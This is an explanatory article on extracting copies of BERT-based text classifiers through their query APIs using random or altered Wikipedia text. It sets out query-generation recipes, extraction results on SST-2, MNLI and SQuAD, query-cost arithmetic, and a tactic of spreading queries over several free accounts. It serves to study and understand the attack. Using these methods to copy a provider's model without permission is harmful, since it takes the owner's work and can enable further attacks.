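# Copying text classifiers with random and nonsensical queries

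## Copying a text classifier through its query interface

A text classifier sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam. Companies often keep such a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Customers send text and get back an answer, but they never see the model's weights, the millions of numbers set during training. Model extraction means copying the model using only this query interface. The copier sends inputs, records the answers, and trains a second model on the pairs. The original is called the victim model, and the copy is called the surrogate.

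*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives two broad reasons why people copy a model. Some want a working model without paying for the data and training behind it. Others want a copy they can study to prepare a further attack, such as finding inputs that the original model will misclassify.

Most of these attacks used inputs that made sense to a person. Then, in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied classifiers by sending them random sequences of words. These classifiers were all fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018.

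BERT is old by the standards of 2026, but models of its type are still heavily used. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) calls them essential for work that does not involve generating text, and cites comparisons in which they matched much larger generative models on well-defined tasks at a fraction of the cost. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) reports that the smaller BERT model alone had 90 million downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2025. Downloads are an indirect measure of use, since one team can download the same file many times and many downloaded models are never put behind a public interface.

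### From BERT to a classifier

Building a BERT classifier takes two rounds of training, the first of which is called pretraining. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained a model on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, hid most of those, and trained the model to recover the originals from the text on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source text. Neither task needs human labelling. The result is an encoder, a network that turns a passage into one vector per token, each of which depends on the whole passage. Anyone can download it in two sizes, with 110 million or 340 million weights.

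The second round, fine-tuning, adapts the encoder to one task. Every input begins with a special marker token, and the encoder's output vector at that position, C, stands for the input as a whole. In the larger model C is 1,024 numbers long. For a task with K classes, the builder adds a single new layer, a matrix W with K rows of 1,024 weights, and computes

p = softmax(C Wᵀ)

The product C Wᵀ is a list of K scores. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving K probabilities that add up to 1.

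W is the only new part, and its values start out random. For a two-class task, it adds 2,048 numbers to the existing 340 million. Training then adjusts both W and the encoder's weights in small steps that raise the probability of the correct class. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the labelled examples for each of their standard classification tasks, and reported that any result in their paper could be reproduced in an hour or less on one of Google's cloud accelerators.

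This recipe matters for copying because it starts from the encoder weights θ*, which Google published. The victim's owner starts with θ* and a random W, fine-tunes on private labelled data, and keeps the resulting weights secret. The copier can also start with θ* and a random W, so before sending any queries they already have whatever the encoder learned about English from those 3.3 billion words. They lack only the final layer and the changes that fine-tuning made to the encoder. Krishna and colleagues suspected that this head start makes extraction easier. It requires the copier to have a suitable pretrained model, but BERT can be downloaded.

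### The extraction loop

The attack itself is short. Call the victim f and the surrogate g.

1. The copier generates m inputs, x₁ to xₘ. They need no labels.
2. The copier sends each input to the victim and records the answer, f(xᵢ).
3. The copier loads a public encoder, attaches a random final layer, and fine-tunes the whole model on the pairs (xᵢ, f(xᵢ)), treating the victim's answers as if they were human labels.
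4. The surrogate g is ready to use on real text.

Researchers test the finished copy on real, labelled text. An actual copier may have no such text, and so no good way to tell how well the copy works.

The procedure resembles distillation, a standard way of compressing a large model by training a small one on its outputs. Krishna and Papernot explain the differences in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?*, a blog post about the 2019 work. Distillation is meant to produce a smaller model, and the person doing it usually has the original model's full outputs and its training data, or similar data. Someone copying a model often lacks the data, may see only the top answer, and does not care about the copy's size.

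How much the copier learns per query depends on what the interface returns. A hard label is only the name of the top class, while a soft label is the full list of probabilities. In the 2019 experiments, a film-review classifier rated the random-word query "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection" 76.54% negative. The soft label for that query is 0.7654 negative and 0.2346 positive, and the hard label is "negative". An interface can also return something in between, such as the top class with its probability.

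With soft labels, the surrogate's training minimises the cross-entropy between the two models' answers,

loss(x) = −Σₖ f(x)ₖ · log g(x)ₖ

where k runs over the classes. The loss is smallest when g returns exactly the victim's probabilities. With a hard label, the top class counts as 1 and the others as 0, so training pushes the surrogate towards certainty even on inputs where the victim was close to undecided.

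Price and rate limits restrict how many queries a copier can send, a number called the query budget. Krishna and colleagues state it as a multiple of the size of the victim's training set, so at 1x the copier sends as many queries as the victim had training examples, and at 10x it sends ten times as many. This makes tasks of different sizes easier to compare, although 1x can mean anything from a few thousand queries to several hundred thousand.

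The last choice is where the inputs come from. In-distribution inputs resemble the victim's training data and the queries its customers send. For a film-review classifier, these are other sentences from film reviews. Wikipedia sentences are out of distribution for that model, and random words are much further out.

### Two standard tasks

The experiments repeatedly use two tasks from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine English-language tests for comparing language models.

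SST-2 consists of film review excerpts that human annotators labeled positive or negative. Many of the training items are sentence fragments, such as "Carries you along in a torrent of emotion", which is labeled positive.

MNLI is harder because the input is a pair of sentences and the answer depends on how they relate. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) took sentences from sources including telephone transcripts, travel guides and government reports. They used each sentence as a premise and asked a crowdworker to write three more sentences, one that must be true if the premise is (entailment), one that must be false (contradiction) and one that could be either (neutral). In one pair, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the second sentence is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy."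 The label is neutral, though one annotator chose entailment. Such disagreements are common, and across the checked pairs, individual annotators chose the consensus label 88.7% of the time.

| | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Input | one sentence or fragment | two sentences |
| Classes | 2 | 3 |
| Training examples (1x budget) | 67,349 | 392,702 |
| Development examples | 872 | 9,815 |

The sizes come from *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023). The MNLI development figure covers the "matched" portion, which draws on the same kinds of source as the training set. Krishna and colleagues scored their models on development sets, so the sizes in the last row affect how much a small gap in scores means. One percentage point on SST-2 is fewer than nine sentences, so a gap of about a point between two surrogates could easily be luck. On MNLI, a point is about 98 pairs.

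Random guessing gets about half of SST-2 right and about a third of MNLI. Devlin and colleagues reported that the larger BERT model scored 94.9% on the SST-2 test set and 86.7% on the MNLI test set. Because a victim like this is accurate but still makes mistakes, judging a copy takes two separate scores.

### Accuracy and agreement

Take n real test inputs with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, and let f(xᵢ) and g(xᵢ) now stand for the top class that each model picks. Then

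accuracy of g = (number of inputs where g(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n

agreement of g with f = (number of inputs where g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / n

Accuracy measures how often the surrogate's predictions match the true labels, while agreement measures how often they match the victim's predictions. Jagielski and colleagues call agreement "fidelity" and point out that the two goals conflict whenever the victim is imperfect, because a faithful copy should repeat the errors that an accurate one should correct.

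Ten invented review fragments show how far the scores can part. The table gives each model's answer, with the wrong ones in bold.

| Test item | Correct | Victim | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a joy from start to finish | pos | pos | pos | pos |
| two hours of nothing | neg | neg | neg | neg |
| warm, funny and sharply written | pos | pos | pos | pos |
| the jokes die on arrival | neg | neg | neg | neg |
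| her best performance in years | pos | pos | pos | pos |
| limp and overlong | neg | neg | neg | neg |
| it lingers for days afterwards | pos | pos | pos | **neg** |
| a plot held together with tape | neg | neg | neg | neg |
| nowhere near as bad as the poster suggests | pos | **neg** | **neg** | pos |
| a fine cast, wasted | neg | **pos** | **pos** | neg |
| Accuracy | | 8/10 | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| Agreement with victim | | | 10/10 | 7/10 |

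Surrogate B is a better classifier than both surrogate A and the victim, but it copies the victim less closely than A does. Someone stealing the model to use as a classifier would prefer B, while someone planning to fool the victim would choose A, because A makes mistakes on the same inputs as the victim.

Accuracy does limit agreement. If the victim errs on a share a of the inputs and the surrogate on a share b, agreement must lie between 1 − a − b and 1 − |a − b|. For Surrogate B that range is 70% to 90%, and its actual agreement is at the very bottom. When both models are highly accurate, the range is narrow and high. High agreement on an easy task is then weak evidence of a close copy, because two accurate models would agree on most inputs even if they were unrelated.

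Perfect agreement is also an unrealistic standard. Jagielski and colleagues ran repeated extractions on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, using the same training data each time. Agreement on test images peaked at 93.7%, even when they also fixed the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. On images made of random pixels, it dropped to between 59% and 66%. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the report also states which inputs were used to measure it. A surrogate can match its victim on real text yet classify nonsense quite differently.

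### Why meaningless text was an unlikely choice

Before 2019, people copying large models started from natural data. According to Krishna and Papernot, the usual assumption was that queries came from the same distribution as the victim's training set. Jagielski and colleagues used a large public collection of photographs to copy a model trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and wrote that learning-based extraction is hard without natural data. Krishna and colleagues write that the earlier large-scale attacks needed at least a small amount of coherent data relevant to the task. "Relevant" may be slightly too strong, since *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists one of those attacks, the image-copying method Copycat CNN, among those that work with data from outside the victim's domain.

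Querying the victim with real reviews made sense because its answers show how it separates praise from complaint, which is what the surrogate has to learn. A string of random words has no correct sentiment, and the victim's training didn't determine how it should classify one, so its answers might reflect accidents of that training run. Worse, the victim might put nearly every random query in the same class, and a surrogate trained only on "negative" answers would learn to give that answer every time. Several earlier attempts with unnatural inputs had run into this problem.

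The 2019 attack still fits awkwardly into the field's categories. Zhao and colleagues place it under "model functionality replication" for text models, which fairly describes its aim. But they also cite it when discussing attackers who hold data similar to the victim's training set. Random words don't resemble that data, so their "data-free" category would suit the attack better. A companion survey from the same group, *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025), cites it both under general copying of a model's behaviour and under attacks that use carefully designed prompts to draw out particular abilities.

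The surrogate's accuracy on real reviews can come only from the public encoder or the victim's answers. The encoder with a random final layer would do no better than chance, because nothing in it determines which class is "positive". So the victim's answers to gibberish must carry some information about real film reviews. It is unclear what that information is, or how much of it a copier would need without starting from a pretrained BERT.

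## Sentiment and inference classifiers copied with random words

Krishna and colleagues built their own victim models by fine-tuning the larger BERT model on SST-2 and, separately, on MNLI. The surrogates started from the same BERT model. The researchers then had to write queries without any film reviews or inference pairs to work from.

### How to write the queries

The RANDOM and WIKI methods both start from WikiText-103, a public collection of Wikipedia articles. The copier keeps the 10,000 most frequent words in that collection, including names and years.

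To make a RANDOM query for the sentiment classifier, the copier then

1. picks a WikiText-103 sentence at random and notes only its length,
2. fills each position with a word from the list, giving every word the same 1 in 10,000 chance, and
3. sends the result to the victim.

Every word has the same chance of being drawn, so these queries don't match the word frequencies of English. Roughly one word in twenty in ordinary prose is "the", but in a RANDOM query "the" is no more likely than "destroyers". One query in the paper was "identifying Prior destroyers Ontario retaining singles". In their blog post, Krishna and Papernot describe the words as drawn according to their frequency in Wikipedia. According to the paper, however, only the question-answering tasks used frequency-weighted draws, and the sentiment queries look like equal-chance draws.

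To make a WIKI query, the copier takes a real Wikipedia sentence and replaces every word that isn't on a list of common words with a random word from the list. One example is "The hamlet was established in Light". Most of the grammar survives, though the topic has nothing to do with films.

Each MNLI query needs two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The premise is a RANDOM or WIKI sentence. To make the hypothesis, the copier duplicates the premise and replaces three randomly chosen words with random words from the list.

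Here is one invented query of each kind. The RANDOM queries have a length of six. The WIKI queries start from the original sentence "The granary was rebuilt after the siege by a local stonemason", assuming that "granary" and "stonemason" are too rare for the list. Words in bold differ between premise and hypothesis.

| Query type | Text |
|---|---|
| SST-2, RANDOM | harbour novel weak 1974 elected beneath |
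| SST-2, WIKI | The guitar was rebuilt after the siege by a local Thursday |
| MNLI, RANDOM | Premise: harbour novel weak 1974 elected beneath<br>Hypothesis: harbour **sister** weak 1974 **closed** **nine** |
| MNLI, WIKI | Premise: The guitar was rebuilt after the siege by a local Thursday<br>Hypothesis: The guitar **until** rebuilt after the **album** by a **eastern** Thursday |

Three replacements don't always change three words, because the copier can pick the same position twice. With an eight-word premise, the chance of picking three different positions is 7/8 × 6/8, or about 66%. In one of the paper's pairs, "ISBN displacement Watch Jesus charting Fletcher stated copper" became "ISBN José Watch Jesus charting Fletcher stated officer", which differs in only two places. The victim classified that pair as neutral with 98.79% probability.

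### Results with as many queries as training examples

Raw accuracies flatter a weak copy, because random guessing already scores 50% on SST-2 and 33.3% on MNLI. The last column of the table below, which gives the results at the 1x budget, corrects for this by counting only the accuracy above chance:

share recovered = (surrogate accuracy − chance) / (victim accuracy − chance)

For RANDOM on SST-2, that is (90.1 − 50) / (93.1 − 50), or 93%. The classes in the SST-2 development set are split 49.1% to 50.9%, according to *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers*, so always choosing the more common class would be barely better than guessing.

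| Task | Model | Accuracy | Agreement with victim | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Victim | 93.1% | | |
| | RANDOM | 90.1% | 92.8% | 93% |
| | WIKI | 91.4% | 94.9% | 96% |
| | WIKI, hard labels | 91.3% | 94.2% | 96% |
| MNLI | Victim | 85.8% | | |
| | RANDOM | 76.3% | 80.4% | 82% |
| | WIKI | 77.8% | 82.2% | 85% |
| | WIKI, hard labels | 77.1% | 80.9% | 83% |

On sentiment, the victim misclassified about 60 of the 872 development sentences. The RANDOM surrogate, whose fine-tuning data contained no film reviews, misclassified about 86, and the WIKI surrogate about 75. WIKI's advantage over RANDOM is probably real, because it also made fewer errors at each of the six other budgets that Krishna and colleagues tried, although a difference of 11 sentences could by itself be luck.

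The RANDOM result also shows that the victim did not put all nonsense in one class, because a surrogate that had seen only one class could not have reached 90.1%. The paper includes six RANDOM sentiment queries with their answers, four negative and two positive, but six hand-picked queries prove little about the tens of thousands of others.

The MNLI copies are clearly worse. The RANDOM copy misclassified over 900 more of the 9,815 pairs than the victim did. Using real Wikipedia sentences closed only 1.5 points of the 9.5-point gap, so ungrammatical premises can't be the main problem. The hypotheses are a more likely cause, because in both methods they are corrupted copies of the premises, while real MNLI hypotheses are newly written sentences.

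### How many of the victim's mistakes the copy repeats

On a two-class task, agreement and accuracy together determine how many mistakes the models share. Two sentiment classifiers disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Let w be the percentage of sentences that both get wrong. The victim errs on 6.9% and the RANDOM surrogate on 9.9%, and they disagree on 7.2%, so

(6.9 − w) + (9.9 − w) = 7.2

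which gives w = 4.8. The surrogate therefore repeated about 42 of the victim's 60 or so mistakes. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the expected number would be about six. The same sum for WIKI gives about 45.

Two BERT models trained independently on real reviews would also share many mistakes, because some review sentences are hard for any classifier. Krishna and colleagues don't report how often two such models agree on SST-2, so we can't tell how much of the agreement here is due to copying.

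MNLI has three classes, so two models can both be wrong and still give different answers. The accuracy and agreement figures therefore give only a minimum for how often the models made the same mistake. The RANDOM surrogate agreed with the victim on 80.4% of pairs but was right on only 76.3%, so the two must have given the same wrong answer on at least 4.1% of pairs. They gave different answers on nearly one pair in five. Krishna and colleagues describe the copies as accurate but poorly matched to their victims, and report that agreement was even lower when measured on new nonsensical text instead of real text.

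### Hard labels

Krishna and colleagues repeated the WIKI attack using only hard labels, and accuracy fell by 0.1 points on SST-2, whose inputs are single sentences, and by 0.7 points on MNLI. They conclude that hiding the probabilities is not a viable defence.

The evidence supports the paper's conclusion about hard labels for WIKI queries, but the paper reports no hard-label run for RANDOM. Hiding the victim model's probabilities might reduce a copy's accuracy more there, because the victim seems to give lower probabilities for its answers to RANDOM queries. Of the six sentiment queries the paper shows for each type, four RANDOM queries received answers with probabilities between 76% and 87%, while four WIKI queries received answers above 98%. The remaining queries may not follow this pattern.

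### Smaller and larger budgets

Krishna and colleagues then varied the number of queries from a tenth of the victim's training set to ten times its size. In the table, "Real data" is the accuracy of a BERT model trained on the same number of original, human-labelled examples. Those rows stop at 1x because that uses all the original data.

| | 0.1x | 0.2x | 0.5x | 1x | 2x | 5x | 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
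| SST-2, real data | 90.4 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 93.1 | | | |
| SST-2, RANDOM | 75.9 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| SST-2, WIKI | 89.6 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| MNLI, real data | 81.9 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | | | |
| MNLI, RANDOM | 59.1 | 70.6 | 75.7 | 76.3 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 77.6 |
| MNLI, WIKI | 68.0 | 71.6 | 75.9 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 79.3 |

Random words are a poor choice for a copier with few queries. With 6,735 sentiment queries, RANDOM reached 75.9% accuracy and WIKI 89.6%, so WIKI classified about 120 more development sentences correctly. RANDOM had recovered 60% of the victim's above-chance accuracy and WIKI 92%. Doubling the number of queries added 11.6 points to RANDOM and one point to WIKI, which was already close to the victim's accuracy.

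WIKI's good results seem more likely to come from BERT's pretraining than from how often the surrogate sees each word. The encoder learned to represent real sentences, and WIKI queries are close enough to real sentences that the surrogate can use those representations straight away. RANDOM might need more queries to show the surrogate each word often enough, but word counts can't explain why WIKI does so well. If queries average 20 words, each word on the list appears about 13 times in RANDOM queries at 0.1x and 135 times at 1x, always among unrelated words. A typical word from the list appears even less often in WIKI queries, because a few very common words make up most of natural text. The budget experiment doesn't test whether pretraining explains WIKI's results.

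Larger query budgets didn't bring RANDOM up to WIKI's accuracy either. From 1x to 10x, RANDOM's sentiment accuracy stayed between 90.1% and 90.5%, a difference of three or four sentences, and never reached the 90.6% that WIKI had at 0.2x. On MNLI, RANDOM peaked at 78.5% with almost two million queries, then dropped by 0.9 points at 10x. The paper gives no measure of spread between runs for these scores, so a drop of that size may be due to chance in one training run. Chance would not easily explain why WIKI led at all 14 combinations of task and budget.

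The summary table in Krishna and Papernot's blog post obscures some of this because its "upto 10x" rows mix best scores with final ones. The table's 91.7% for WIKI on SST-2 came from the 0.5x budget, and no larger budget matched it.

The "real data" rows help show how good the copies are. A classifier trained on 6,735 correctly labelled review sentences scores 90.4%, about the same as the best RANDOM copy at any budget. On MNLI, a classifier trained on a tenth of the real data beats every copy in the table by at least two points. Extraction is therefore attractive mainly to someone who has no labelled data and can't easily get any.

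### Why the second sentence matters on MNLI

The MNLI attack mostly fails without the rule for making hypotheses. Krishna and colleagues tried various generators, all apparently at the 1x budget, and tested the resulting surrogates on real pairs.

| Words in the premise | Hypothesis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random, MNLI vocabulary | Drawn independently | 54.6% |
| | Shuffled copy of the premise | 66.6% |
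| | 1 word replaced | 76.7% |
| | 2 words replaced | 77.0% |
| | 3 words replaced | 78.1% |
| | 4 words replaced | 77.7% |
| Random, full WikiText-103 vocabulary | 3 words replaced | 74.6% |
| Random, top 10,000 WikiText-103 words (RANDOM) | 3 words replaced | 76.3% |
| Real WikiText-103 sentence | Another real sentence | 52.0% |
| | Shuffled copy of the premise | 56.1% |
| | 1 word replaced | 72.8% |
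| | 2 words replaced | 74.6% |
| | 3 words replaced | 76.0% |
| | 4 words replaced | 76.5% |
| Real sentence, rare words replaced (WIKI) | 3 words replaced | 77.8% |

Krishna and colleagues attribute the pattern to the classes the victim assigned. When the two sentences had nothing in common, it almost always predicted "neutral" or "contradiction". When the hypothesis was a shuffled premise, it generally predicted "entailment". When the hypothesis was the premise with a few words changed, it predicted a fairly even mix of all three.

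The tendency to answer "entailment" for shuffled copies is a known weakness of models trained on MNLI. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested four such models, including the smaller BERT, on sentence pairs that reuse the same words with a different meaning. One type swaps subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". BERT answered "entailment" for every such pair. The MNLI training data reinforces this tendency. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and found 2,158 where the answer is entailment and 261 where it isn't. Their test sentences were grammatical, and Krishna's victim models were the larger BERT, but a shuffled string of random words is an extreme case of the same pattern.

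A lopsided set of answers hurts the copier because predictable answers carry little information. The most that a hard label can convey, on average, is its entropy,

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of queries that the victim puts in class k. Three equally common classes give 1.58 bits per answer. If "entailment" never appears and the other two are equally common, the figure drops to 1 bit. If one class takes 98% of the answers and the others 1% each, it is 0.16 bits, about a tenth of the balanced case. The paper doesn't give the real shares, so these are only illustrations.

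Class imbalance also limits accuracy directly, because a surrogate that never predicts "entailment" can get at most about two thirds of real MNLI pairs right. The surrogates trained on independent sentences scored well below that limit, so class balance may not be their only problem. Their training data also had no nearly identical sentences with different labels, and this contrast could be what teaches a surrogate to compare a premise with its hypothesis. The generators changed both class balance and this contrast, so separating their effects would require building a balanced set of pairs with little overlap, or discarding answers from the word-replacement set until it was as lopsided as the others.

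Vocabulary also matters, but less. With three replaced words, random draws from MNLI's own vocabulary gave 78.1%, compared with 74.6% for draws from all of WikiText-103. Restricting WikiText-103 to its 10,000 most frequent words recovered about half of the difference. The 78.1% is slightly above WIKI's 77.8%, so nonsense in MNLI's vocabulary did about as well as mostly real sentences in a different one. But a copier would need some access to the victim's training data, or a good guess about it, to know that vocabulary.

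The paper is inconsistent about the source of the replacement words for RANDOM hypotheses. In the step-by-step description, they come from the top 10,000 Wikipedia words, but the comparison table lists the MNLI vocabulary. The table entry is probably a mistake, because Krishna and colleagues state that none of their generators relies on the victim's data. If the entry is correct, MNLI's vocabulary contributed slightly to the 76.3% result.

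### How much the copier has to know about the task

Although the queries are meaningless, the rule for pairing premises with hypotheses draws on knowledge of the task. With words from the MNLI vocabulary, making the hypothesis by replacing three words of the premise, instead of drawing it independently, raised the copy's accuracy from 54.6% to 78.1%. Chance is 33.3%, so the copy's margin above chance rose from 21 points to 45, and more than half of the final margin depended on this rule. Krishna and colleagues explain that they chose it because premises and hypotheses in MNLI often share many words.

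Still, the rule takes little knowledge to devise. It contains no labels or example sentences, and anyone who read a description of the service would learn that it compares two sentences. A copier who didn't think of overlap could also find it by experiment, without any labelled text. They could send a few hundred queries from each of several generators, count the classes returned, and keep the generator with the most even mix.

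It's less clear that a copier could make all the other choices so well. Krishna and colleagues tried drawing words with equal chance and weighting them by frequency, and kept whichever worked best for extraction on each task. They needed real labelled examples to score the copies, and a copier may have none. Lacking them hardly matters for choosing the number of replaced words. Any number from one to four gave between 76.7% and 78.1% with the MNLI vocabulary, so a bad guess would have lowered the score by at most 1.5 points.

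The sentiment attack has no such rule. Its RANDOM queries use only a list of common words and the lengths of Wikipedia sentences, and nothing in them refers to films or opinions, so the 90.1% on SST-2 is better evidence that nonsensical queries can copy a classifier than any of the MNLI results.

### What the queries cost

Krishna and colleagues estimate that a provider would charge $62.35 for the queries in the 1x attack on SST-2 and $387.82 for those in the 1x attack on MNLI. These figures exclude the cost of computing time for training the surrogate.

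The estimates come from Google's sentiment and entity analysis services, which charge by the unit, with one unit for every 1,000 characters or part of 1,000 in a request. According to Google Cloud's *Pricing* page from May 2019, the first 5,000 units each month were free, the next 995,000 cost $1.00 per thousand, and the four million after that cost $0.50 per thousand. A single review sentence fits easily into one unit, so the sums are short:

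SST-2: (67,349 − 5,000) × $0.001 = $62.35

MNLI: (392,702 − 5,000) × $0.001 = $387.70

The paper's MNLI figure is 12 cents higher because a few inputs run past 1,000 characters and count as more than one query. Krishna and colleagues measured those lengths on the original datasets, not on their nonsense queries, but at these prices it makes almost no difference. Google didn't sell an inference classifier, so they assumed an MNLI query would cost the same as a sentiment query, reasoning that a model of the same size would need about the same computation. This is a bigger assumption, because a company with a specialised model might charge far more.

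Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing* page for 2026 still has the same free allowance and tiered prices, so the same queries would cost $62.35 and about $388. The $1.00 price is for a thousand units, although the page's layout could suggest it is for one. The Indonesian edition, *Harga Cloud Natural Language*, gives the price of one unit as $0.0010.

Amazon charges less for short texts. The price page for AWS's text analysis service, *Amazon Comprehend*, lists a price of $0.0001 per 100-character unit, with a minimum of three units per request, so each query of up to 300 characters costs $0.0003. The table applies both price lists to several budgets. The Google column includes the free allowance and assumes that the copier sends all queries in one month. The Amazon column leaves out the free allowance and assumes that no query exceeds 300 characters, although some of the longer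 MNLI pairs would.

| Task and budget | Queries | Google | Amazon | RANDOM accuracy | WIKI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 0.1x | 6,735 | $1.73 | $2.02 | 75.9% | 89.6% |
| SST-2, 1x | 67,349 | $62.35 | $20.20 | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| MNLI, 0.1x | 39,270 | $34.27 | $11.78 | 59.1% | 68.0% |
| MNLI, 1x | 392,702 | $387.70 | $117.81 | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| MNLI, 5x | 1,963,510 | $1,476.76 | $589.05 | 78.5% | 79.7% |

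In the cheapest row, less than $2 worth of altered Wikipedia sentences, at Google's prices, was enough to train a sentiment classifier that came within 3.5 points of its victim. A similar result from random words would cost between $30 and $60. Both sums are too small to deter most copiers, so for sentiment the choice between random words and natural text matters more when a provider limits the number of queries than when it only charges for them.

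Krishna and colleagues point out that a copier could avoid even these prices by spreading the queries over several accounts and using the free allowance of each. With 5,000 free units per account each month, 14 Google accounts would cover the whole 1x attack on SST-2 in one month.

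## Question answering, and what a model's answers to nonsense contain

A sentiment or inference classifier outputs one of two or three classes. Krishna and colleagues also copied two question-answering models. One of them could take its answer from anywhere in a passage, so a single reply could give the copier far more information than a label like "positive" or "negative" does.

### Finding an answer in a passage

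That model's task was SQuAD 1.1. Crowd workers created the dataset by reading Wikipedia paragraphs, writing questions about them and highlighting the answers, according to *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020). The model receives a paragraph and a question, and returns a span, which is a run of consecutive words from the paragraph. This is still a form of classification, because the final layer scores every word as a possible start and a possible end of the answer.

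There are two usual ways to score a span. Exact match counts only answers identical to the reference. F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of P, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, and R, the share of the reference's words that the model included. If the reference is "King Charles III" and the model picks "Charles III", P is 1, R is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8, while exact match gives zero. Researchers average F1 over all questions and usually multiply it by 100. To measure agreement between the copy and the victim, they use the victim's answer as the reference.

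The table shows the F1 scores on real questions. At 1x the copier sends 87,599 queries.

| Budget | Real data | RANDOM | WIKI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1x | 84.1 | 60.6 | 72.4 |
| 0.2x | 86.6 | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| 0.5x | 89.0 | 75.8 | 83.8 |
| 1x | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| 2x | | 81.9 | 87.4 |
| 5x | | 84.8 | 88.4 |
| 10x | | 85.8 | 89.4 |

SQuAD has no obvious score for guessing, but *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2019) provides a rough floor. In that paper, the larger BERT model scored 12.0 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 with the whole question deleted. Measured from that floor, RANDOM at 1x recovered 85% of the victim's score and WIKI 94%. RANDOM's share is close to its 82% on MNLI and well below its 93% on SST-2.

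The gap is wider on exact match, where the victim scored 83.9%, WIKI 77.1% and RANDOM 68.5%. So the RANDOM surrogate often found roughly the right place in the passage but started or ended the answer at the wrong word.

Extra queries helped RANDOM much more on SQuAD, where it gained another 6.7 points between 1x and 10x, than on sentiment, where it stopped improving at about 1x. RANDOM needed about 876,000 queries to come within 0.3 points of the score WIKI reached with a tenth as many. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of the 1x attack at $115.01, using the Google prices given earlier. If the passages keep the same average length, the 10x attack would cost about $1,095, so a copier who can download Wikipedia has little reason to run it with RANDOM.

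### What makes a nonsense question useful

WIKI uses real Wikipedia paragraphs as passages, while RANDOM uses strings of words drawn according to their frequency in Wikipedia. Both form a question by drawing 5 to 15 words at random from the passage, putting a word such as "What" or "During" in front, and adding a question mark at the end. For a paragraph about the 1915 evacuation at Suvla, the WIKI question was "For The proximity to the from untenable more?" and the victim model answered "Ottoman forces".

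Krishna and colleagues also trained surrogates on variants of these queries.

| Passage | Passage words only (F1) | With opening word and "?" (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Real Wikipedia paragraph | 81.7 | 86.1 (WIKI) |
| Random words by frequency, Wikipedia paragraph lengths | 71.0 | 79.1 (RANDOM) |
| Random words by frequency, SQuAD paragraph lengths | 70.7 | 80.7 |
| Random words with equal chance, SQuAD paragraph lengths | 52.8 | 72.6 |

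Weighting the words by frequency added 8.1 points when the questions had an opening word and question mark, and 17.9 points when they didn't. The equal-chance draws came from the full WikiText-103 vocabulary, so they filled the passages with rare words and almost never included "the" or "of". Part of the gain from weighting may come from avoiding rare words. The word list for the sentiment attack already excluded rare words, which may be why equal-chance draws worked best there.

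The opening word and question mark added between 4.4 and 19.8 points, and they helped most where the passage was least like English. An opening word can hint at the type of answer. Sen and Saffari built a crude program that returned the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when" and so on. On four of five question-answering datasets, its score was over 40% of a fine-tuned BERT's. But the opening word alone helped little on SQuAD 1.1. When Sugawara and colleagues reduced each question to its question word, BERT scored 15.2 F1, only 3.2 points more than with no question. The opening word probably helps in combination with the passage words that follow it. Krishna and colleagues always added the opening word and the question mark together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

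Taking the question's words from the passage probably matters more, because repeated words are a strong clue in real SQuAD questions too. Sugawara and colleagues replaced every word in the passages and questions with a code made of its part of speech and a number, so that "Virgin" might become "@noun7" wherever it appeared. The codes hid the words' meanings, so a model could only match patterns of codes between question and passage. A BERT model trained on them still scored 61.2 F1, two thirds of its normal 91.5. Nonsense questions preserve that kind of match, so a surrogate can learn to use it from the victim's answers.

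The source of the passages hardly mattered as long as they were real. A surrogate trained on nonsense questions about SQuAD's own paragraphs reached 78.1% exact match, one point more than with WIKI, so a copier would gain almost nothing from knowing which paragraphs the victim's owner had used.

### Yes-or-no questions

BoolQ, the other task, pairs a paragraph with a yes-or-no question. The dataset is small, with 9,427 training examples. The victim was not very good at the task, answering 76.1% of the development questions correctly, compared with 62.1% for always giving the more common answer.

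RANDOM failed on BoolQ. Krishna and colleagues report that the surrogate's training did not converge, meaning it never settled into a working classifier. They suggest this may be because a yes or no conveys little information about such a complex task, or because a victim that is often wrong gives the surrogate poor examples to learn from.

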